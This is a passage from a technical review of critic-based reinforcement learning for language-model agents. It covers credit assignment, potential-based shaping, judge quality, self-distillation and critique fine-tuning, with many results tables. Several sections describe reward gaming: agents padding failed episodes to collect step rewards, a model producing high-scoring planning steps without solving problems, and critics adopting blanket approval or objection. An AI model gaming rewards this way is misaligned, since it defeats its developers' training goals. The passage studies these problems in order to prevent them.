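In a failed episode of 20 turns with one fatal error, a critic that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of good turns would, on average, flag the error 0.8 times and good turns 1.9 times (10% of 19). About 30% of its flags (0.8 ÷ 2.7) would be correct. An outcome reward would penalize all 20 turns, so only 5% of its penalties would be correct.

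| Turns in the failed episode | Turns flagged on average | Critic's blame that is right | Outcome's blame that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 67% | 20% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 30% | 5% |
| 100 | 10.7 | 7% | 1% |

False alarms matter more as episodes get longer. For most of the turns it flags in a 20-turn episode to be actual mistakes, this critic would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 4% of good turns. At its current false-alarm rate, it would also flag two good turns in a successful 20-turn episode, which is one reason to keep the outcome reward alongside the critiques.

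Training can tolerate many such mistakes because they partly cancel out. Over many episodes, the critic flags the fatal kind of turn eight times as often as a sound one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the limit for GRPO with a noisy pass/fail grader. Learning goes in the right direction as long as

1 − (share of bad answers the grader accepts) − (share of good answers it rejects) > 0.

The critic in the example gets 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. If this value is below zero, training makes the agent worse. The analysis concerns grades for whole answers, so applying it to single turns is an extrapolation.

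However, the calculation treats the critic's mistakes as random. If a critic is right about most turns but consistently flags one useful habit as a mistake, such as double-checking a file, training removes that habit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) observes that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether locating the error helps more than just having a capable model judge the answer. A teacher model finds the first mistake in a wrong answer, and training penalises only what comes from that point on. The comparison is GRPO with the same teacher judging the answer as a whole. On mathematics problems, locating the mistake scored 1.0 to 3.4 points higher across six pairings of teacher and student. With Qwen3-32B teaching a 4B student, it scored 64.6, compared with 61.2 for whole-answer judging and 61.7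 for ordinary GRPO. On coding problems, the advantage ranged from zero to 1.2 points.

The teachers were all much stronger than the students, but they did not have to locate mistakes precisely. Even with a correct reference solution, Qwen3-32B placed the first mistake an average of 3.3 sentences away from where people placed it. A wrong reference solution did far more harm, reducing the model's accuracy at judging whether answers were correct from 91% to 60%.

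This approach may not work well for agents. In a proof, everything after a false step is suspect, but an agent that writes broken code sees an error message and can fix the code on its next turn. A rule that penalises everything after the first mistake would penalise the repair too. Han and colleagues leave agents to future work.

### When a long failure pays more than a short success

MAPPA's scores are never negative, so when training adds them up, every extra turn increases the total. Suppose the Modeler finishes in two turns and the coach gives each a 9, which counts as 0.9. Its first turn is credited with 1.8. Another Modeler uses all five of its turns on code that doesn't work. The scoring instructions give 4 or 5 for a turn where the agent tried but its code had errors, so this Modeler's first turn is credited with 2.0 to 2.5, more than the successful one's. Subtracting the batch mean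 doesn't help, because it lowers both totals equally. MAPPA's short turn limits keep this problem small, but with 50 turns, the failing Modeler's first turn would be credited with at least 20.

Rewarding intermediate steps can teach an agent to collect rewards without reaching the goal, which is an old problem in reinforcement learning. In the 1990s, researchers rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for making progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that when language models write the rewards, a bonus at every step can favour longer episodes or delay the ending.

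Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw something similar when training models on mathematics with a score for each solution step. When they summed the scores, training collapsed almost immediately because the model learned to produce high-scoring planning steps without solving the problem. They replaced the sum with the lowest score in the solution, which extra steps can't raise. Training on step scores alone then matched training on verified answers in about 30% as many training steps.

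Averaging the scores doesn't fully prevent padding. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the average step score made up 40% of the reward and the final verdict the other 60%, and the number of steps still rose steadily during training, presumably because easy, correct steps raise an average. *CriticSearch* avoids this problem by giving each episode only one unit of credit to divide among its turns. Another option is to have a judge give each turn a weight and multiply it by the outcome reward, as *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) does in a baseline. Padding doesn't increase the total reward if the weights add up to one, but when the outcome reward is zero, every turn's reward is zero too.

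A more general solution is potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Instead of asking how good a turn was, the developer asks how promising the situation is before and after it. This estimate is called the potential, Φ, and the extra reward for a turn is

γ × Φ(state after the turn) − Φ(state before the turn),

where γ is the discount, the weight that training gives to a reward one turn later. With γ = 1, each estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything in the middle cancels. If the potential at the end of every episode is set to zero, the extra rewards always add up to −Φ(start).

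Suppose a critic puts the Modeler's chances at 0.5 when it begins.

| Attempt | Critic's estimates | Extra rewards | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two turns | 0.5, 0.8, end | +0.3, −0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Failure in five turns | 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, end | +0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.1, −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |

The rewards in a failed episode add up to −0.5 however long it lasts. Even if the critic's estimates were completely wrong, the best strategy would be the same as with the outcome reward alone. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that this form is necessary, because any other kind of added reward can make a worse strategy look best unless more is known about the task.

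According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, including in failure. Otherwise the total shaping reward depends on how promising the critic found the final state, and an agent could gain by failing in a state the critic rates highly. The credits in *TRACE* cancel in the same way, but their total depends on the final state, so they lack this guarantee. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that the discount in the formula must match the one used for the agent's rewards, and that the potential may depend only on what happened before the turn.

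That last condition rules out a critic that reads the whole episode, as in *CriticSearch*. Its estimate for the starting state can differ between attempts at the same task, so it no longer subtracts the same amount from each. The critic can still see the correct answer, since that is the same for every attempt.

There is also a less obvious cost. Under MAPPA's rule of adding up all rewards from a turn onwards, the cancellation leaves

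credit for a turn = outcome − Φ(state before the turn).

The critic's estimate of the situation after the turn has cancelled out, leaving only a baseline. Like the baseline a value network provides, it can reduce noise but can't identify which turn caused a failure. To get turn-by-turn blame from the critic, training has to give more weight to the immediate change in Φ than to later changes, as *VETTA* does with its value network. The agent then learns faster if the critic's estimates are good, but learns the wrong things if they are bad. Weighting all the changes equally protects training from the critic's errors but leaves most of the critic's information unused.

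*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) recommends that developers who use language-model scores put them in this form or justify not doing so. MAPPA and *CriticSearch* do not use it. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for language-model agents, but sets every potential to zero in its experiments and so trains on the outcome alone.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

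Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* that choosing a judge by how often it is right can be misleading. They trained two small models to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions, with a 3B or a 20B judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. The judge gave each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a score from 0 to 10. They measured the judges' accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models.

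For both judges, the more accurate feedback format was usually the less useful one for training. The 20B judge's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings, but training on the ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. The 3B judge's ratings were more accurate than its verdicts in three of four settings, but training on them produced the better model in only three of eight comparisons.

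One reason ratings can work better than a true/false checklist is that they produce fewer tied scores, which give GRPO nothing to compare. A checklist often gives several answers the same total. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and training can't favor the best of the top six. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings, including those with the 3B judge, where they mostly didn't help, so finer scores seem useful only if the judge can make real distinctions with them. The effects were also small. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, the two formats differed by less than 0.02 on a scale where 1 means meeting every criterion.

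Asking the judge for its verdict before its critique gave the best model, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 cases, with the clearest benefit for the 3B judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes a mistaken critique first, the mistake carries over into the verdict. If training uses only the score, having a weak critic write its reasons first may therefore do more harm than good.

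Judging all the criteria in one call takes less compute than judging them separately, but it produced more ties in seven of eight settings and lower accuracy in seven of eight. It also made the 3B judge more lenient, especially towards criteria early or in the middle of the list. The critic in *CriticSearch* also labels all of an episode's searches in one call. Its episodes have at most four searches, which leaves little room for this kind of drift, but a 50-turn episode would leave much more.

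## Can an agent learn from the words of a critique?

A score from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits (log₂ 11), however much the critic wrote before giving it. Even an accurate score can only make an agent more or less likely to repeat something it has already done. If the Data Engineer never saves X_test.pkl in any attempt, low scores won't show it what to do instead, but a comment that names the missing file will.

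Researchers have tried four ways of training an agent on the text of feedback. The agent can revise its work after reading the feedback and then train on the revision. It can learn to predict each token as it would if it could see the feedback. It can learn to write critiques of its own mistakes. Or it can learn from a critic that forecasts, in words, how the episode will go. In some of these experiments, the feedback is an error message from a program or a solution from an answer key rather than a critique, and success with those doesn't show that a critic's comments would work as well.

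### Revising failed answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, studied problems that a model had not learned to solve from outcome rewards. After GRPO training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Base still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. Training for longer or on eight times as many problems barely helped. The researchers then gave the model one of three kinds of comment on its failed solutions and asked it to try again.

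| Comment on the failed solution | Correct revisions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that it is wrong | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| The same statement plus the correct answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| A model's step-by-step critique | 36.5% | 55.4% |

The first row is a rough control, since a model will solve some problems by luck on a later try. The second row is surprising, because the model could have copied the answer. The critique did far better than either, although a critic that can solve the problem may put much of the solution into its comments.

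Critique-GRPO trains a model on its own critique-guided revisions when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, so GRPO alone would give each an advantage of zero. The model reads a critique of each attempt and revises it, and the method adds some of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first. With one correct revision in a group of nine, the mean reward is 0.11. The method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.89 and each failure gets −0.11. Training then makes the revised answer more likely given the problem alone, without the critique, and gives extra weight to tokens in the revision to which the model currently assigns low probability.

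The feedback can come from a program that checks the answer against a key, or from a critic whose final verdict also serves as the reward. The main critic for the 7B model was GPT-4o, a much stronger model. The table shows average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that removes some biases from the update.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
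|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, bare statement of failure | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, statement and correct answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Telling the 7B model only that it failed produces 2.0 of the 4.4 points gained over Dr. GRPO. Nearly half of the improvement therefore comes from making the model try again and training on the results, with no explanation of the mistake. Much of the average gain also comes from AMC 2023, a test of only 40 problems, where the number of correct answers rose from 16 to 25. The mean gain on the other seven tests was 1.8 points.

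Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method to Dr. GRPO one at a time. Training on a randomly chosen critique-guided revision added 0.6 points, and selecting better revisions added another 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving extra weight to unlikely tokens, which emphasised what the critiques had changed.

A stronger critic wasn't essential. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 when it criticised its own answers, almost the same as with the separate critic. The 7B learner scored 48.0 with critiques from a 7B model trained specifically to write them, and 46.8 with critiques from Llama 3.1 405B. Tripling the length of the critiques to about 2,000 tokens lowered the learner's score from 47.1 to 46.0. Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions made training unstable and reduced accuracy, so the model was using their content.

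### From one comment to a signal for every token

Self-distillation can use feedback without generating a revision. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) presents a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes "range(1, n + 1)", and the feedback is "Don't include n."

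SDPO shows the model the question and the feedback, and recalculates how probable each token of the original answer would have been. The model with the feedback in view acts as the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. For each possible token,

advantage = log (probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it).

With invented probabilities, part of the answer might look like this:

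| Possible next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "range" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "+" after n | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| ")" after n | 0.08 | 0.85 | +2.36 |

The comment applies to the whole answer, but it changes the model's predictions only where the answer would have to differ. Training makes "+" less likely at that point and the closing bracket more likely, even though the model never wrote the bracket there. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

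Written as a loss, the method minimises the sum over all positions of

Σ p(token) × log (p(token) ÷ q(token)),

where p is the student's probability, q is the teacher's, and the inner sum runs over possible tokens. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions match. Training holds q fixed during each update, so the student moves towards the teacher and the teacher doesn't drift towards the student. The extra cost is small because recalculating probabilities is much faster than writing new text.

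In the main experiments, the teacher received a program's error messages and failed tests on programming tasks, along with a successful attempt from the same group if there was one. On science and tool-use tasks, it received only the successful attempt. None of this feedback was a critique from another model. With Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, which has 131 programming-contest problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Across the science and tool-use tasks, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%, although GRPO scored higher on biology with both models tested.

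The program's output alone wasn't enough for these gains. After 60 training steps, the model scored 39.9% when its teacher saw only that output, 42.6% when the teacher saw only a successful attempt, and 48.3% when the teacher saw both. Error messages are therefore useful alongside a known solution, but this experiment gives little reason to think they can replace one. They did help on very hard problems with no successful attempts yet. When Hübotter and colleagues let the model train on a single such problem while trying to solve it, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

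The student must also be able to understand the feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5B model, but its lead over GRPO grew with model size. Mixing the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, clearly helped a 0.6B model but slightly hurt an 8B one.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested self-distillation with real critiques. The critic was Qwen3-235B and the learner was Llama-3.1-8B, so this was far from peer feedback. The learner answers a question, reads the critique and answers again. Training then adjusts the probability of the second answer given only the original question, which makes the method close to Critique-GRPO. The main difference is the baseline:

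advantage of a second answer = its reward − mean reward of the first answers.

If one of eight first answers is correct and the critiques lead to eight correct second answers, each second answer gets 1 minus the first answers' average of 0.125, or +0.875. Comparing the second answers with one another would give them all zero, so the learner would get no signal when the critiques worked best.

The table shows how often the trained learner's first answer was correct without a critique. In a second version of GRPO, the learner also saw critiques during training and received rewards for both answers.

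| Task | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| MATH500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% |

Letting the learner read critiques during ordinary reinforcement learning did little to improve its first answers, except on Binary Matrix. It learned to use critiques but still depended on them. On the puzzles, self-distillation removed this dependence, but the gain on MATH500 was small. Self-distillation worked less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with a note that the answer was correct or incorrect, so the explanations did contribute.

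### Does the student learn what the feedback was about?

Several 2026 papers question what self-distillation teaches. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, worked out what the token advantages measure. If the model's predictions with and without feedback fit together as one consistent set of probabilities, the advantages along an answer add up to

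log (probability of the feedback given the question and answer ÷ probability of the feedback given the question alone).

A token therefore earns credit for making the feedback easier to predict, whatever the reason. In one programming example, an import statement and a stock opening phrase earned about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Such tokens may be common in successful answers to many kinds of problems, but they don't help solve this one.

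Shen and colleagues find this generic part by keeping the answer and feedback but swapping in an unrelated question. If the teacher still assigns a token high probability, that token has little to do with the original question. Their method, CREDIT, subtracts a tenth of the token's log-probability under the unrelated question from the token's advantage. This adds about 1% to training time. Across five science and tool-use tests, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 66.0 with SDPO to 67.0, and OLMo-3-7B's from 63.8 to 68.2. More than half of the OLMo gain came from biology, where each method's score is uncertain by about 12 points. Subtracting too much removed useful signal and lowered accuracy.

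Another objection is that a small step towards a better teacher can reduce the student's average reward. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. Their example has an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. The probabilities here are invented to show the effect.

| Answer | Student | Teacher | After a small KL step | After the repaired step |
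|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (1) | 10% | 60% | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Mediocre (0.5) | 60% | 1% | 48.2% | 54.1% |
| Bad (0) | 30% | 39% | 37.3% | 30.9% |
| Average reward | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The student gives the mediocre answer 60 times as often as the teacher does, so the KL step mainly lowers the probability of that answer. Much of the freed probability goes to the bad answer. A student that matched the teacher exactly would still earn 0.61, so the example shows only that training can make the student worse along the way. But training may stop before the student matches the teacher, and in SDPO the teacher itself keeps changing.

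SDPO also updates each token using only the disagreement between teacher and student at that token. The teacher may assign high probability to an early choice that still leads to problems later. In a two-step example by Agrawal and colleagues, accounting for later disagreement raises the average reward from 1/3 to 2/5. Agents would often face this problem, because one turn can lead to a failure in a later one.

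Their repair, DistIL, changes the loss so that a small step mixes in some of the teacher's probabilities, as in the last column of the table. It also passes disagreement at later tokens back to earlier ones. The guarantee of improvement covers only small steps and assumes the update doesn't change which situations the student encounters. With Qwen3-8B, DistIL averaged 76.1% on four science subjects, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench v6, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%.

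Better losses help only if the student learns from the feedback. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, compared teachers that saw a worked solution with teachers that saw only the problem. On mathematics, the teachers without the solution often did as well or better. The largest gains came when a teacher that reasoned at length trained a student that answered without a visible reasoning trace, so the student seems to have learned an ability the model already had. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) retested SDPO and a related method on code, science, tool use and mathematics. The gains did not consistently extend to unseen problems, and the updates aligned only weakly with the direction that would increase reward.

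The student may also learn to copy predictions that depend on privileged information, which the teacher has and the student doesn't. *DemoPSD* (2026) points out that when a teacher has seen the solution, its predictions at a numerical answer reflect that knowledge rather than reasoning the student could reproduce. Proposed fixes include using the teacher only to set the size of an update, or reducing its influence according to how uncertain it is. *MASS* (2026) masks parts of the privileged information so that training doesn't rely on one fixed view of it. The critical review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) cites an experiment in which privileged information reduced accuracy by up to 17%, and attributes the drop to the kind of information used, not to self-distillation itself.

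A final difficulty is that the teacher in SDPO only recalculates probabilities and never works out in writing where the answer went wrong. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) draws on earlier findings that locating an error can require explicit reasoning. A model can do that reasoning while writing a critique, so the next question is what happens if the agent learns to write one.

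### Training the agent to explain its mistakes

Song and colleagues added a second task to reinforcement learning, in which the learner had to predict the critic's comments on its answers. It then solved 88.0% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles on the first try, more than with self-distillation, and 56.7% of MATH500. The researchers suggest that success signals are too rare early in training to shape many of the model's internal features, while critiques provide plenty to learn from on every failed answer. Their mathematical argument for this uses a much simplified model.

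*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested critique training on agents that work over many turns rather than giving single answers. It used two environments, WebShop and the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders while following company rules. The critic, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every turn of the agent's own episodes and wrote a one-sentence explanation and a corrected action for each mistake.

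On τ²-Bench, the critic saw the reference actions, the scoring criteria and the customer's hidden situation, and on WebShop it saw the target product. On WebShop, it was instructed to justify each comment only by what the agent could see on the screen, to avoid teaching the agent to act on hidden facts. On τ²-Bench, it also had to judge whether each step was critical to success, because otherwise it tended to mark every step as wrong.

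The method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), leaves the mistake in the transcript and adds a fixed message saying that a coach has flagged it. The agent then trains to write the critic's explanation followed by the corrected action. At test time there is no coach or message. To isolate the effect of the critique, Zeng and colleagues kept the episodes and the critic's annotations the same and changed only what the agent trained on. The table gives success rates in per cent.

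| Environment and agent | Before training | Correction, mistake shown | Correction, mistake removed | Critique only | Critique and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 57.6 | 52.1 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
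| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 58.0 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 57.9 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 37.1 | 31.6 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

Training on critiques and corrections beat the standard method of training on corrections with the mistake removed in all eight cases. The average lead was 8.4 points, but that includes a lead of 27.3 points for Nemotron on WebShop. The other seven averaged 5.6. With only 60 test tasks on τ²-Bench and 100 on WebShop, a lead of two or three points in a single case could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for a lead in all eight.

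Training on critiques alone beat training on corrections alone in every row, by 5.0 points on average when the mistake stayed in view. The agent got better at acting even though it never practised the right action for the flagged turns. However, a critique often implies the right action. For example, an agent that learns to write that it searched without the requested colour has more or less learned what to search for.

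The Gemma 4 31B rows show self-critique, with the same model as both agent and critic. It improved by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop, but the critiques added only 2.7 and 1.4 points over corrected actions. The critic had the answer key, so it was not the agent's equal even here.

That key mattered more than careful instructions to the critic. Zeng and colleagues removed the key and had the critic annotate the same τ²-Bench episodes again.

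| Critic's information | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic (before training) | 24.5 | 42.4 | 47.8 |
| Only what the agent could see | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 |
| With the answer key | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |

Removing the key reduced performance by 7.5 points on average, and cutting the detailed instructions to a bare minimum reduced it by 2.7. Even without the key, training on the critiques improved all three agents, by 7.3 points on average, but their critic was a much larger model. The study didn't repeat the test with Gemma 4 31B as its own critic, so there is no result for a true peer without privileged information.

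Copying the critic's successful behaviour was less reliable than learning from its critiques. Agents trained on complete WebShop episodes from Gemma 4 31B succeeded 15% to 19% of the time, worse than before training, because they kept searching without buying anything. On τ²-Bench, copying did slightly better than CAFT for the two small Gemma models but 7.0 points worse for Nemotron. An equal mix of copied episodes and critique data was best for both Gemma models, at 53.7% and 60.1%, but no mix improved on critique training alone for Nemotron.

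The agents also needed training on their correct turns, which CAFT gives a tenth of the weight of their mistakes. Leaving these turns out lowered Nemotron's τ²-Bench score from 60.3% to 53.2%, and raising their weight to a half lowered it to 54.7%.

A second round of episodes and critiques raised WebShop scores by 5.3 points on average. On τ²-Bench, it raised the scores of the two small Gemma models by 1.6 and 3.1 points, but the self-critiquing 31B model fell from 69.4% to 65.4%. CAFT also improved later training on outcome rewards. In a test with Nemotron on τ²-Bench, GRPO ended about 5 points higher on unseen tasks when it started from the CAFT-trained model than from the original one. The CAFT-trained model matched the original's best score after about 60 of 300 steps. Starting from a model trained on copied episodes gave higher rewards during training but no improvement on unseen tasks.

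Zeng and colleagues also let the critic correct mistakes live, to see whether trained agents needed less help. On WebShop, corrections per episode fell from 5.3 to 2.8 for Gemma 4 E4B and from 6.0 to 2.7 for Nemotron. But the success rate with live corrections also fell, from 80% to 68% and from 81% to 75%. The agents had learned to avoid the mistakes the critic noticed, and the mistakes it missed did more damage. A drop in corrections can therefore overstate how much an agent has improved.

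### Forecasting the outcome in words

A critic without an answer key can still learn from how episodes turn out. *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, or NLAC (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), replaces the number that a value network outputs with a written forecast. For example, after the Data Engineer's last turn, the critic might predict that the Modeler will finish normally, the Analyst will fail to open X_test.pkl, and the reward will be zero.

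A single language model proposes actions, forecasts their results and critiques them. For each proposed action, it writes a short summary of how the rest of the episode is likely to go, including the reward. After it acts and the environment responds, it makes a new forecast from the new situation and combines this with what just happened. The model is then trained to bring its earlier forecast closer to the combined version. Value networks learn from one turn to the next in much the same way, but with numbers instead of text. The model also turns its forecast into a critique, uses the critique to revise the proposed action, and is trained to choose the revised action on the first attempt. All the feedback comes from the model itself and from actual results.

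The table shows success rates on 500 retail and 500 airline tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-Bench. Training used only retail tasks. The third method uses the same kind of written forecasts to pick the best of several actions the agent proposes, instead of revising one.

| Method | 7B, retail | 7B, airline | 32B, retail | 32B, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% | 14% | 52% | 41% |
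| GRPO | 32% | 11% | 49% | 39% |
| Forecasts, best of several actions | 29% | 19% | 51% | 36% |
| NLAC | 42% | 22% | 56% | 43% |

The written forecasts were not especially accurate. Hong and colleagues had a separate model convert each critique into a probability of success, then measured how much of the variation in results these probabilities explained. The figure was 0.33 on retail tasks and 0.26 on airline tasks, compared with 0.41 and 0.28 for a critic trained to predict a number directly, and 0.18 and 0.14 for an untrained language critic.

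A less accurate critic can still produce a better agent if its words help the agent find actions it wouldn't otherwise have tried. In support of this, NLAC scores 3 to 13 points higher than picking the best of several actions, even though both methods use written forecasts. However, the paper doesn't train an agent with the numerical critic it measured. The closest comparison is PPO, which has its own value network, but it differs from NLAC in other ways, and with the 32B model it trails NLAC by only 4 and 2 points.

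NLAC had no consistent advantage over PPO on mathematics problems. The whole solution counts as one action in these problems, so the critic had no later turns to forecast and predicted only the final reward. NLAC scored 56.2% with the 7B model, compared with PPO's 52.3%, and 72.7% with the 32B model, compared with PPO's 73.4%.

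## What makes a critic's feedback useful to the agent it criticises?

NLAC's agents improved with help from a critic whose forecasts were not especially accurate. This is possible because predicting failure is only part of a critic's job. A critic reviewing the Data Engineer's last turn can detect the error by judging that the turn will lead to failure, explain it by pointing out that X_test.pkl is missing, and cause a better next action if the Data Engineer reads the comment and saves the file. If the critic only detects the error, the Data Engineer has to guess what to fix, and even a perfect explanation doesn't help if the Data Engineer ignores it.

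Researchers mostly measure whether a critic detects errors and how its feedback affects the next action, because a program can check a verdict or a final answer but not an explanation. Explaining errors may be the hardest part in long episodes. Even the most capable models struggle to explain why an action might be wrong when an episode is long and company rules apply, a problem that *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, tries to address.

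### Accurate verdicts, vague advice

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained critics the usual way, by having them imitate a stronger model. They collected about 10,000 of that model's critiques, keeping only those with correct verdicts. They then tested the critics on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems. R1-Qwen-14B, the second agent in the table, reasons at length before it answers.

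| Agent | Score alone | Critic | Correct verdicts | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.4% | Itself, untrained | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.4% | Trained by imitation | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 49.2% | Itself, untrained | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 49.2% | Trained by imitation | 78.9% | 51.4% |

The trained critics were much better at judging answers, but the agents' revisions barely changed. When Tang and colleagues read the critiques, they found that some reached correct verdicts through flawed reasoning. Others located the error but then made a vague suggestion or restated the problem.

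The 80.6% may also be less impressive than it looks. Qwen2.5-14B gets about 86% of these problems wrong, so if the same share of the test answers were wrong, a critic that rejected every answer without reading it would have scored higher.

To get better advice, Tang and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning with a two-part reward:

reward = 1 if the verdict is correct + λ × share of revised answers that are correct.

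The second part counts only when the critic correctly rejects a wrong answer. If the agent then writes eight revisions and three are correct, the critic earns 1 + 0.375 with λ = 1.

With Qwen2.5-14B, 600 training steps that rewarded only correct verdicts (λ = 0) raised the score after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%. Another 300 steps raised it to 21.2% with both parts of the reward and to 19.6% with verdicts alone. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding correct verdicts, even though imitation had improved verdicts without improving the advice. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning lengthened the critiques from about 500 tokens to 3,500, which left room to work through the solution. Better verdicts also help directly, because the agent revises only the answers that the critic rejects. For R1-Qwen-14B, adding the second part of the reward raised the 2025 AIME score by 1.2 points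 but slightly lowered the scores on two other tests.

### Useful advice from a poor judge

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on school mathematics problems, at first rewarding it only for the agent's revised answers and not for the accuracy of its own verdicts. The critic and the agent started from the same 3B model. When the reward was 1 for a correct revised answer, the critic became too cautious. It stopped the agent from spoiling correct answers but got few wrong ones fixed. They then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a correct one and only 0.2 for keeping a correct one. This made the critic too aggressive, so it got more wrong answers fixed but put more correct ones at risk. Under each reward, the critic became better at judging either correct or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

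Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's first answer is correct 66% of the time, and that an objection from the critic leads it to fix 30% of wrong answers and spoil 20% of correct ones. (The last two figures are invented.) A critic could then follow one of two habits without reading the answers at all:

| Critic's habit | Average reward, 1 for any correct revision | Average reward, 1 for a fix and 0.2 for staying correct |
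|---|---|---|
| Always approve | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Always object | 0.63 | 0.21 |

The first reward favours blanket approval and the second favours blanket objection.

Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. The first rewards only correct verdicts. The second rewards correct revisions, adds 0.2 for a correct verdict, and penalises the critic for drifting far from the first-stage model. The table shows results with a 7B agent and critic on MATH (competition problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra questions).

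| Critic's training | MATH, score after revision | MATH, correct verdicts | AQuA, score after revision | AQuA, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7% | – | 63.4% | – |
| Imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Imitation, then rewards for the agent's later success | 53.9% | 71.4% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| Imitation, then two stages | 58.4% | 85.2% | 65.8% | 78.1% |

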